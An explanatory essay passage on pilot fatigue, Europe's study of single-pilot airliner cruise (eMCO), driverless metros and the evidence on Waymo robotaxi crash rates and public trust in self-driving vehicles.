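Fatigue makes pilots unfit to fly far more often than suicidal intent does. In October 2026, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, published a survey in which 76.8 per cent of respondents reported at least one "microsleep" in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. A microsleep is an involuntary sleep of a few seconds.

The survey asked pilots how often they had experienced short, uncontrolled periods of sleep, nodded their heads or fought to keep their eyes open, according to Slovenske novice's *Šokantna vseevropska študija* (2026). They could answer never, 1 to 4 times, 5 to 9 times, or 10 or more. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, wrote that more than three in four had reported falling asleep on duty, but that 76.8 per cent also includes any pilot who had once struggled to stay awake and succeeded, so the survey can't show how many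 actually slept. Sega's *Над 75% от европейските пилоти са заспивали неволно по време на полет* (2026) adds that 24.7 per cent reported five or more episodes, which is harder to attribute to a single bad night.

The safety consultancy Baines Simmons ran the survey online for the ECA from 4 August to 7 September, so the answers cover the busy summer season. Blick's *Plus de 75% des pilotes européens disent se sont déjà endormis* (2026) reports that 7,198 captains and co-pilots in 32 countries responded. They chose to take part, and tired pilots had more reason to. The mix of respondents can also change greatly between surveys. Pilots from Swiss operators, for example, numbered 771 in 2023 but only 97 in 2026.

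The ECA represents more than 44,000 pilots, according to Israel National News' *Risk in the skies*. If all the respondents were among them, about one in six answered. Even if none of the others had felt drowsy, about one pilot in eight would have had an episode in four weeks. The true share is probably between one in eight and three-quarters. ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023) reports 75 per cent from the previous survey, but self-selection could have inflated both results.

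The ECA also has an interest in the findings, since it is campaigning for stronger oversight of airlines and protection for pilots who report fatigue. A director of Baines Simmons told reporters that the survey reflects pilots' own accounts and does not measure accidents or incidents, according to Mediafax's *Trei din patru piloți europeni recunosc că au ațipit în cockpit*. *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues*, by the transport workers' federation ETF, describes a June 2026 study by the regulator that gives the findings some support. EASA found that aircrew fatigue and communication problems were the most consistent warning signs across its evidence, although it acknowledged important gaps in the incident data.

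The survey also suggests that sharing their passengers' fate does not make pilots as cautious as passengers might hope. Fifty-two per cent of respondents said they had flown at least once in the previous three months when they should have declared themselves unfit. When too tired to fly, 24.2 per cent usually fly anyway without reporting it. Only 11.9 per cent trust their airline's reporting system. Pilots who fly tired risk their own lives along with their passengers', but presumably they expect to complete one more flight safely and see a dispute with management as a more immediate threat.

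### What the second pilot adds

Trust in a captain should also depend on the particular flight. A captain's skill and record may justify a great deal of trust in general, but less when the captain has barely slept. Passengers cannot tell when this is the case, but the other pilot has a much better chance of noticing and can suggest a rest or take over. European rules allow a pilot to take a short planned nap in the cockpit if the workload permits, which makes sense only because the other pilot is flying.

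This protection is weaker than it looks if both pilots are tired. Suppose each is too drowsy to respond for 1 per cent of the cruise. If their drowsy spells were independent, both would be unresponsive for 0.01 per cent of it. But two pilots on the same roster have often had the same early start or sleepless night, so the spells will coincide more often. On a Batik Air flight in Indonesia in January 2024, the captain was resting when the first officer, who had been helping to care for month-old twins, fell asleep too. The Straits Times' *3 in 4 pilots report dozing off or fighting sleep while flying planes* reports that the captain woke about 28 minutes after the first officer's last radio call and found the aircraft off course. It landed safely with its 153 passengers.

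A second pilot is part of the reason to trust the first, provided the second is awake, in the cockpit and willing to object. A flight attendant who sits with a lone pilot for a few minutes can open the door and call for help, but cannot judge the flying or land the aircraft.

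## The European study of airliners flown by one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have asked Europe's regulator, EASA, to consider letting one pilot fly an airliner through much of the cruise while the other sleeps. A research team examined the idea for EASA and published its final reports in June 2025. The team could not show that this arrangement would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls, but it also did not show that the arrangement would be more dangerous.

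### One pilot awake, or one pilot on board

Under the manufacturers' proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots work together during take-off, climb, descent and landing. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), the pilots brief each other during cruise and one then rests for up to two and a half hours, provided the autopilot is on, nothing important has failed and the crew expect no bad weather. The other pilot must wake the resting pilot if any of these conditions changes.

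Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under European guidance, a pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and must then wait 20 minutes before taking control. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while another sleeps, as on Air France 447. The manufacturers' proposal to fly long routes with fewer pilots would make the time a pilot flies alone about three times as long and could remove the extra pilot.

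Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would go much further, with only one pilot on board from take-off to landing. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, consider who or what could replace the second pilot. A flight attendant trained as a backup would have to be on every flight and stay in practice, which would use up some of the savings. An operator on the ground would have to supervise several flights, since one operator per flight would save nothing. That operator would depend on a secure radio link and might go from boredom to overload within seconds.

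The other candidate is automation. If a lone pilot collapsed just after take-off, the aircraft would have to detect this almost at once, then choose an airport, fly there and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that such an aircraft must in practice be able to fly itself, and that the pilot would be useful mainly for making decisions when something unforeseen happens. Under eMCO, the automation would only have to keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot took over.

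American accident data show how much a second pilot can help. Between 1980 and 1989, investigators recorded 51 cases of a pilot becoming incapacitated on a scheduled airline flight, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. In the 32 cases on charter and similar flights, 32 people died, all of them on aircraft with a single pilot. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a lone pilot who fainted briefly and recovered might never have been recorded. The single-pilot aircraft also lacked the emergency landing systems that some small aircraft now have.

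### The survey and the two simulators

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, and the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) ran the simulator experiments. The team began with a risk framework that set out what two pilots do in situations such as a fuel leak, a fire or a sick passenger. The team then worked through each situation again with one pilot asleep. It drew its evidence from earlier research, interviews with the industry, a survey of pilots and two experiments.

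Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, describe the survey, which airlines and pilots' unions circulated in late 2023. It drew 6,645 complete responses, of which the team used 6,300. Another 4,646 people started the survey but did not finish it.

Far fewer pilots took part in the experiments. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, tested five crews in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig.

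| | A350 experiment | A320 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 18 | 10 |
| At the controls alone | The second in command | The captain |
| Resting pilot | Waited outside the simulator | Slept in the cockpit seat |
| Emergencies | A passenger's heart attack; in a second flight, the loss of two hydraulic systems | A closed destination airport, then an engine fire |

The A320 team wanted ten crews to fly twice each, once with the rest period interrupted and once without. After ten months of recruiting, it had five crews, who flew once each. The pilots had to arrive at three in the morning and were paid only their expenses, whereas those in Munich were offered €500. Fischer and colleagues add that the subject had become politically sensitive among pilots, which may also have kept some away.

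### Nobody to check the decision

Airline pilots check each other's actions and decisions throughout a flight. For example, one pilot may set a new heading, and the other confirms that it matches the controller's instruction. Zon and Roelen expect that computers could do some of this checking for predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that would replace it in general. Pilots who check their own work can easily repeat a mistake because they still hold the belief that caused it.

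In the A350 experiment, a passenger on a simulated flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires fell ill off Portugal, seemed to recover, then had a heart attack. Lisbon was the obvious place to land, but its weather was getting worse and the airport eventually closed. One pilot, flying alone, overlooked the closure and turned towards Lisbon. He noticed his mistake only after the captain returned, while explaining what had happened, and the crew went to Faro instead.

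The mistake wasted a few minutes in the simulator, but it could have mattered more if the crew had discovered it during the approach. Explaining the decision to the captain was enough to reveal the error, without him having to spot it himself. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that a lone pilot could get some of the same benefit by describing the problem aloud, even to a rubber duck.

But having a second pilot doesn't always prevent this mistake. In another crew, the captain had been back for some time when he also chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. That crew ended up heading for Rabat. The experiment had no crews who faced the same events with two pilots throughout, so it can't show how often an ordinary crew would make the mistake.

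The hydraulic failures put lone pilots under more strain. Their median rating for mental demand was 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.0 for the flight with the sick passenger. Two pilots gave 10, and two gave zero. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed because a warning sounded. Several pilots said the A350's automation had made the emergency manageable and that an older Airbus would have been much harder to handle alone.

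### A captain who may not act

The A350 experiment also raised a problem of command. The resting pilot was always the captain, who remained responsible for the flight but, after being woken, had to wait 15 minutes for any grogginess to pass before touching anything or joining in a decision.

Five of the nine captains broke this rule on the flight with the sick passenger and six on the flight with the hydraulic failures, often by calculating landing distances or discussing where to go. They had not slept, so they had less reason to wait than a captain who had just woken. But captains would probably also break the rule in a real emergency, given that they broke it in a calm simulator.

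The pilots left at the controls had to either choose an airport without the captain, who was legally in charge, or lose time by waiting. In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot started a diversion without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and four of those eight crews later changed the destination. One pilot who did wait kept flying towards Iceland and away from airports in Britain after both hydraulic systems had failed, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible.

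One co-pilot said afterwards that the choice of airport was not his to make, but that 15 minutes was a long time to wait. Airlines could reduce the problem by having the crew agree on diversion airports before the captain rests. That would help with foreseeable emergencies, though the weather at those airports can change, as it did at Lisbon.

Lone pilots must also decide when to wake the captain. Four woke the captain after the first or second call about the sick passenger, and five waited until the doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Some pilots said they would wait longer on a real flight. A co-pilot may not want to wake a captain for a passenger who turns out to be fine. Waking the captain could also mean landing early if the flight could not legally reach its destination without the planned rest.

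### Waking up to an engine fire

People are often groggy and think less clearly just after waking, a state researchers call sleep inertia. Earlier research found that it can last up to 35 minutes, more than twice as long as the A350 captains had to wait. Pilots are also poor judges of their own grogginess and may think they have recovered when they have not.

In the A320 experiment, the crews had slept for about three and a half hours the night before. Three of the five crews had their rest interrupted after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The two resting pilots whose sleep the team could measure had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started.

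These three crews dealt with the fire about as quickly as the two crews whose resting pilot had been awake for an hour. They pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work.

The similar times are only mildly reassuring. An engine fire has a well-rehearsed checklist, and sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed. The pilots had also woken from light sleep in the morning, which tends to cause less grogginess than waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night. The experiment did not analyse how well they chose a diversion airport, a decision that sleep inertia might have impaired more.

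The pilot flying alone may be as much of a concern as the one resting. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. On a normal flight, they could have drunk coffee, eaten something or talked to a colleague. In all five crews, one pilot flew alone while the other rested, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from that of an early start and a long morning.

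Some emergencies leave a resting pilot no time to recover from sleep. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. Zon and Roelen consider it unclear whether this is possible.

They also point to the problem of toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits to the toilet, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for a rest period of up to two and a half hours. A pilot who cannot wait would leave the aircraft to somebody who has just woken up.

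### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

Incapacitation ranges from sudden death to mild confusion that the pilot doesn't notice. Complete incapacitation is rare. Roelen and colleagues cite American research for a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, but Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite the same research and give 0.45 per ten million hours. Even at the higher rate, a pilot would become incapacitated in about one in 900,000 rest periods of two and a half hours.

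Milder cases appear to be thousands of times more common. Pilots who answered the survey had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which would be about once in 200 rest periods. But the survey did not define the term, and many respondents seem to have included ordinary tiredness. The figure is best read as a sign that pilots often see colleagues who are not at their best, rather than as a rate of medical emergencies.

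A colleague in the next seat can spot a strange answer, closing eyes or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question to find out more. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and individual times ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen use this average as the standard for an automatic detector. That standard is rather weak, because it comes from a single old experiment and crews now have more training in watching each other.

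None of the sensors the team reviewed matched a human colleague. Chest electrodes measure the heart accurately but are uncomfortable, and wristbands are less precise. Sunglasses and changing light can interfere with eye-tracking cameras. Designers also have to choose between false alarms and late ones, and a system set to avoid false alarms may take several minutes to detect that a pilot is asleep. Privacy law may rule out some medical monitoring, and many pilots would refuse it.

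Even at the higher of the two incapacitation rates, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 hours of solo flying would wake the resting pilot needlessly about 2,200 times for every real incapacitation.

Some Boeing airliners already have a system that shows a message if the pilots have not touched certain switches or the radio for a set time. But pilots may have nothing to do for long stretches of a cruise, so the system must either wait a long time or prompt them often. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but even if they always recognised the problem, they would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, five times the 90-second standard. They might also miss mild confusion, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

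### "Cannot be sufficiently demonstrated"

EASA concludes that an equivalent level of safety between eMCO and two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", within the limits of the research and with the current cockpit design as the reference. It names five main concerns: detecting incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physical needs such as using the toilet.

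This finding is about the evidence and does not show that eMCO is less safe. To show that, the team would have had to compare accident risks under the two arrangements, and its experiments were much too small. One of nine lone pilots chose the wrong airport, which is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 48 per cent. Even 18 perfect A350 flights would have proved little, because lone pilots could still have been making serious mistakes on up to 15 per cent of such flights.

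The burden of proof is on those who want to change the rules, so a regulator can reasonably refuse permission without evidence of harm. However, the study did not prove that flying with one pilot is dangerous.

The study did find some real weaknesses. Zon and Roelen judge that existing sensors are slower and less accurate than a colleague, and that crews would probably detect incapacitation later under eMCO. Better equipment might change these findings, but a larger experiment with the same equipment probably would not.

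The manufacturers say they are developing such equipment but did not give the researchers details, so Zon and Roelen could not estimate how well it would detect an unwell pilot or help a returning one catch up. Companies have commercial reasons to keep designs secret. They can fairly object that the team judged a future aircraft by the standards of a present-day cockpit, but a better test would have required the information they withheld.

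### Who wants one pilot, and who doesn't

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long parts of the cruise. In a December 2022 presentation, Airbus listed its aims for the aircraft, which included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, coping better with failures and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims closely match the problems the study later identified, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone has solved them.

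Manufacturers would like to sell airlines an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long routes, but the savings are uncertain. Zon and Roelen expected new costs for equipment and training and no clear economic benefit, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. Airlines would gain if regulators let two pilots work longer flights because each had slept during part of the flight, but a tired pilot would then be under more pressure not to wake a colleague.

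Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews. In 2019 ALPA, the American union, published a white paper on the dangers of single-pilot operations, and it has campaigned on the issue since. The unions' members would have fewer jobs if long flights needed fewer pilots. They also know the work better than anyone else, and the experiments support several of their concerns, such as the loss of cross-checking and the strain of being alone. Pilots in the A320 experiment also said that junior pilots learn from senior ones during quiet hours in the cruise, and would have fewer chances to do so with smaller crews.

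*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among those consulted, along with the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA. As unions and the public paid more attention to the study, EASA had the team cut back its publicity. In September 2023, it asked the researchers to stop promoting their website, and they dropped plans for a LinkedIn account. EASA also decided against presentations at public events, but it published the technical reports, including the findings that were awkward for the manufacturers.

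EASA says it is working with the industry to explore the idea, provided that safety does not fall. It has no date for allowing eMCO. According to EASA, the 2025 edition of its safety plan focuses its rule-making on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. In the longer term, a "smart cockpit" that monitors the pilots and reduces their workload might make smaller crews possible, but the equipment must first be shown to be beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. Any approval for flying a whole airline trip with one pilot would come even later.

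This order makes sense because a detector that misses a drowsy pilot does little harm while a second pilot is sitting alongside. It would also produce the data the study lacked. But regulators cannot learn from two-pilot flights how pilots behave alone for hours, so they would still need better experiments on that.

EASA would also have to reconcile eMCO with its May 2026 recommendation that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. A pilot asleep in the next seat might satisfy the wording, but one asleep in a bunk outside the cockpit would not.

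### Lone pilots in Citation jets

A 2026 dispute in the United States about lone pilots concerned business jets. In September, the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets that otherwise need two. It then began to consider a way to restore the exemptions.

Flying a small jet alone is not unusual. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list more than a dozen Citation models that European certificates allow one pilot to fly, as well as the HondaJet and the Pilatus PC-24. The certificates depend on the cockpit equipment. A lone HondaJet pilot, for example, must have a working autopilot. On commercial flights, however, Europe's two-pilot rule applies even to these jets.

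Regulators accept more risk in small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in a crash. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers. A good safety record for lone pilots in Citations would therefore not be enough to justify flying an A350 with one pilot.

Researchers could still use such a record to study a question they could not answer with the European simulator tests, because some of these jets fly with one pilot on some days and two on others. They could compare accident rates per flight hour for one-pilot and two-pilot flights in the same model. They would have to allow for differences between the pilots, since an owner who flies alone at weekends may have much less practice than a professional crew. They would also have to allow for the lack of a resting colleague whom a lone Citation pilot could wake for help.

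## Driverless metros and robotaxis

Metros and robotaxis (driverless cars that people hail like taxis) already carry passengers with no driver on board, while nobody sells tickets for an airliner without a pilot. Passengers on these services have acted on their trust, not just imagined a journey for a questionnaire. One robotaxi company has published enough data for researchers to compare its cars to human drivers.

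### How a train runs without a driver

Europe's Rail (2026), a research partnership between the European Union and the rail industry, describes four grades of train automation above manual driving. Trains at the top two grades have no driver, and those at the fourth need no staff on board. Airport shuttles and some city metros, such as Copenhagen's, run at these two grades.

Unattended metros work because engineers have removed most of what makes driving difficult. The trains have the track to themselves, so they never meet cyclists or oncoming cars. Trackside computers monitor the position of every train and send each one a point it must not pass. An onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can stop before that point, and brakes if the train exceeds it. On many lines, platform doors keep people off the track by opening only when a train has stopped in line with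 them. Staff in a control centre watch the line, talk to passengers over an intercom and send colleagues to a train in trouble.

If a train loses contact with the trackside computers, it brakes automatically. Stopping can leave passengers stuck in a tunnel, and a burning train should continue to a station if it can. But in most failures, stopping gives staff time to find out what is wrong.

In 2011 and 2012, Paris replaced the driver-operated trains on Line 1, its oldest metro line, with unattended ones. Controllers, station staff and maintenance workers remained. Everyone who takes Line 1 now relies on the automation, but full trains don't prove that passengers trust it, just as full cabins on the 737 MAX don't prove that passengers trust the aircraft.

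British attitudes suggest that familiarity with automated trains does little to make people comfortable with them. Kennedys, a law firm, found that only 31 per cent of people in the UK were comfortable with the idea of autonomous trains. The firm calls this surprising because London has had automated trains since the 1960s, on the Victoria line and later the Docklands Light Railway. But a Victoria line train still has a driver in the cab, who works the doors and starts the train, and a Docklands train carries an attendant who can drive it if necessary. Londoners, like airline passengers, are therefore used to automation with staff on board. Some respondents may also have pictured a fast intercity train instead of a metro.

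### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95 per cent range |
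|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The ranges in the last column are based on the number of Waymo crashes, and would be wider if they allowed for errors in the human estimate. The range for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo's percentages imply only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if it doesn't get the report in time. If two more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 91 per cent. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

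The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. For crashes in which anyone was injured, Waymo gives these numbers:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
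| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver seems to have hit the robotaxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares a national sample of police-reported crashes with the reports that all American operators of automated vehicles must file. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal.

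A driverless car that brakes abruptly could help cause rear-end collisions while seeming less at fault than it is. Jang found no sign of this, since the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were not stationary more often than the human-driven ones. This doesn't rule out abrupt braking as a cause, because a car can brake abruptly without stopping.

### How fair the comparison is

Waymo built its human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of how far people drive. It included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and left out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. It counted each vehicle in a crash rather than each crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing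 a robotaxi with the rate per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo also adjusted the human injury benchmark, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The adjustment comes from a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but Waymo's injury rate is lower than the human rate even without it.

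The benchmark does not account for the time of day, and it covers all drivers, including those who are drunk or exhausted. It therefore shows what happens if a Waymo car replaces an average vehicle on the road. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would need a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data that would allow one.

Insurance claims partly address the objection that the benchmark includes old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with the company. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent models.

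The best independent check on Waymo's safety figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo cars with human drivers on crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles, and human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06. With 64 Waymo crashes, the 95 per cent range for that reduction is about 60 to 76 per cent. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

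Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction for San Francisco, but its figure covers only injury crashes, includes later miles and uses a benchmark weighted towards busier districts.

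Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Teoh and his colleagues first discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or weren't really crashes. They then had to judge which of the rest a human driver would have reported. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the result and points out that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. These choices affect the result, but they would have to be badly wrong to remove a threefold difference.

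Another objection is that nobody can be hurt inside an empty robotaxi. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, 66 per cent of those with human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28 per cent of those with driverless cars. The figure for driverless cars with someone inside was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. Empty seats therefore cannot explain most of the reduction.

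The evidence justifies considerable trust in Waymo's cars on city streets in places where they have driven many miles, but not the same trust in every robotaxi. According to Axios, Waymo is the only major operator that releases its driverless mileage. The others must report crashes but don't have to report how far they have driven, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash reports alone cannot establish the risk per mile.

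### Remote staff who advise the car

In an unusual situation, a Waymo car can send a request for help to a human agent, which the company calls remote assistance. The agent gives the car information about its surroundings, such as that a lane beside some traffic cones is open, and the car continues to do the driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who studied Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, describe Waymo's ride service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely".

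Companies mean different things by "driverless". In the federal crash reports, Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, whereas Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Jang points out that a remote operator may be steering the car, in which case a human is arguably driving it. Of the 456 crashes Jang counted with no driver of any kind, 455 were Waymo's.

Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Its crash record therefore reflects both the cars and the remote staff, just as an airline's record reflects both its pilots and its automation, so it does not show how well the cars would do without remote help.

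The arrangement resembles the last one in NASA's air-taxi experiment, in which the aircraft fly themselves and a manager on the ground only sends them updates. But a robotaxi that can't handle a situation can stop and wait for advice. If the agent takes a minute to answer, the wait delays the passenger and annoys the drivers behind. An air taxi would have to keep flying until the answer came.

Waiting in the road also carries some risk. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not those in which nothing touches the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits someone else. The police records behind the human benchmark also omit untouched vehicles, so the comparison is consistent. It could still miss some harm if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do.

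### What people in eight countries think

In November 2026, the polling company YouGov published *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains and metros?* Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* gives the survey's results on how comfortable people would feel riding in a self-driving car.

| Country | Very or fairly comfortable | Very or fairly uncomfortable | Don't know |
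|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% | 12% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| United States | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% | 12% |
| France | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% | 7% |

The Auto Express article describes the British figure of 73 per cent as discomfort with allowing driverless cars on the roads, but its table shows that the figure is about riding in one. More than 60 per cent of Britons also expected driverless vehicles to be bad for jobs, and someone who worries about taxi drivers' livelihoods could oppose robotaxis and still feel safe riding in one.

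Safety is part of the concern, though. In another YouGov survey, 25 per cent of Americans said they would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 80 per cent in a car with a human driver. Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* reports that 74 per cent of people in Britain worried about unpredictable situations. In a survey published by London Datastore, Londoners' most common concern was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected events, such as emergencies. Airline passengers give the same reason for wanting a pilot.

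People in Phoenix or Los Angeles who feel safer with an average human driver than with a Waymo are showing undertrust. That judgment is harder to make about respondents in Poland or Italy, because Waymo's American record does not show how another company's car would perform in Warsaw or Naples. Questions about "self-driving cars" in general also cover companies with no published record, and some wariness about those is reasonable.

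People may also apply a stricter standard to machines. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey by the car-services company Cox Automotive, in which 64 per cent of those who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained that people expect these cars to be flawless but accept the record of human drivers. Waymo may already meet the survey respondents' standard, since 82 per cent fewer injury crashes would presumably count as significantly safer. They may not know its record, or may not believe it.

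### People who have taken a ride

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 40 per cent of those who had taken a ride said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not (Pew Research Center, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026).

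The same figures could arise even if riding did nothing to build trust. Imagine 1,000 people, 70 of whom are very comfortable with driverless cars from the start. Twenty of those 70 try one, and so do 30 of the other 930. If nobody's opinion changes, 20 of the 50 riders are very comfortable, or 40 per cent, and so are 50 of the 950 non-riders, or about 5 per cent. People who were already very comfortable would have to be about nine times as likely as others to take a ride, which is quite possible for a new service in a few cities.

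Cox's survey comes closer to measuring a change, because riders reported on their own opinions. Eighty-three per cent said their perception of autonomous vehicles had improved after riding in one. This is better evidence that riding helps, but it relies on riders' memories of what they used to think, and all of them had been willing to get in. The effect could be quite different for people who would refuse a free ride. Researchers could measure it by offering rides to randomly chosen people and later questioning everyone, including those who declined.

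It is unclear how many people have ridden in a driverless vehicle. Cox found that about one person in five had used a robotaxi, four times Pew's share. *I have been in a driverless car… probably!* (Moran, 2026) reports that 11.5 per cent of UK adults surveyed said they had been in an automated vehicle, but only 6 per cent actually had. Some of those who were mistaken had presumably been in a car that helps its driver with steering or braking.

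In Singapore, riders and the general public differ widely in their trust in autonomous vehicles. The country's transport authority surveyed 2,330 passengers of autonomous vehicles between July and September 2026, and 98 per cent said they had felt safe, according to Standart's *Автономните автомобили превземат улиците на Сингапур*. In YouGov's survey, only 43 per cent of Singaporeans were comfortable with riding in a self-driving car. Vehicles in early trials also often carry a safety operator, which would reassure passengers for the same reason a backup pilot does.

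The passengers were more confident than the evidence justified. Singapore's autonomous vehicles had covered about 189,300 kilometres in nine months without an injury. At the injury crash rate in Waymo's human benchmark, human drivers would average about 0.44 injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about 64 per cent of the time. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

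A rider learns little about the risk from a single trip. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have an injury crash about once in 53,000 five-mile trips. A car ten times as dangerous would have one about once in 5,300, so more than 99.9 per cent of first-time passengers would still arrive without an injury crash and might well feel reassured. They do learn something by watching the car give way and keep its distance, but most of what makes a ride comforting, such as smooth braking, would be the same in an unsafe car.

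### Why an aircraft is different

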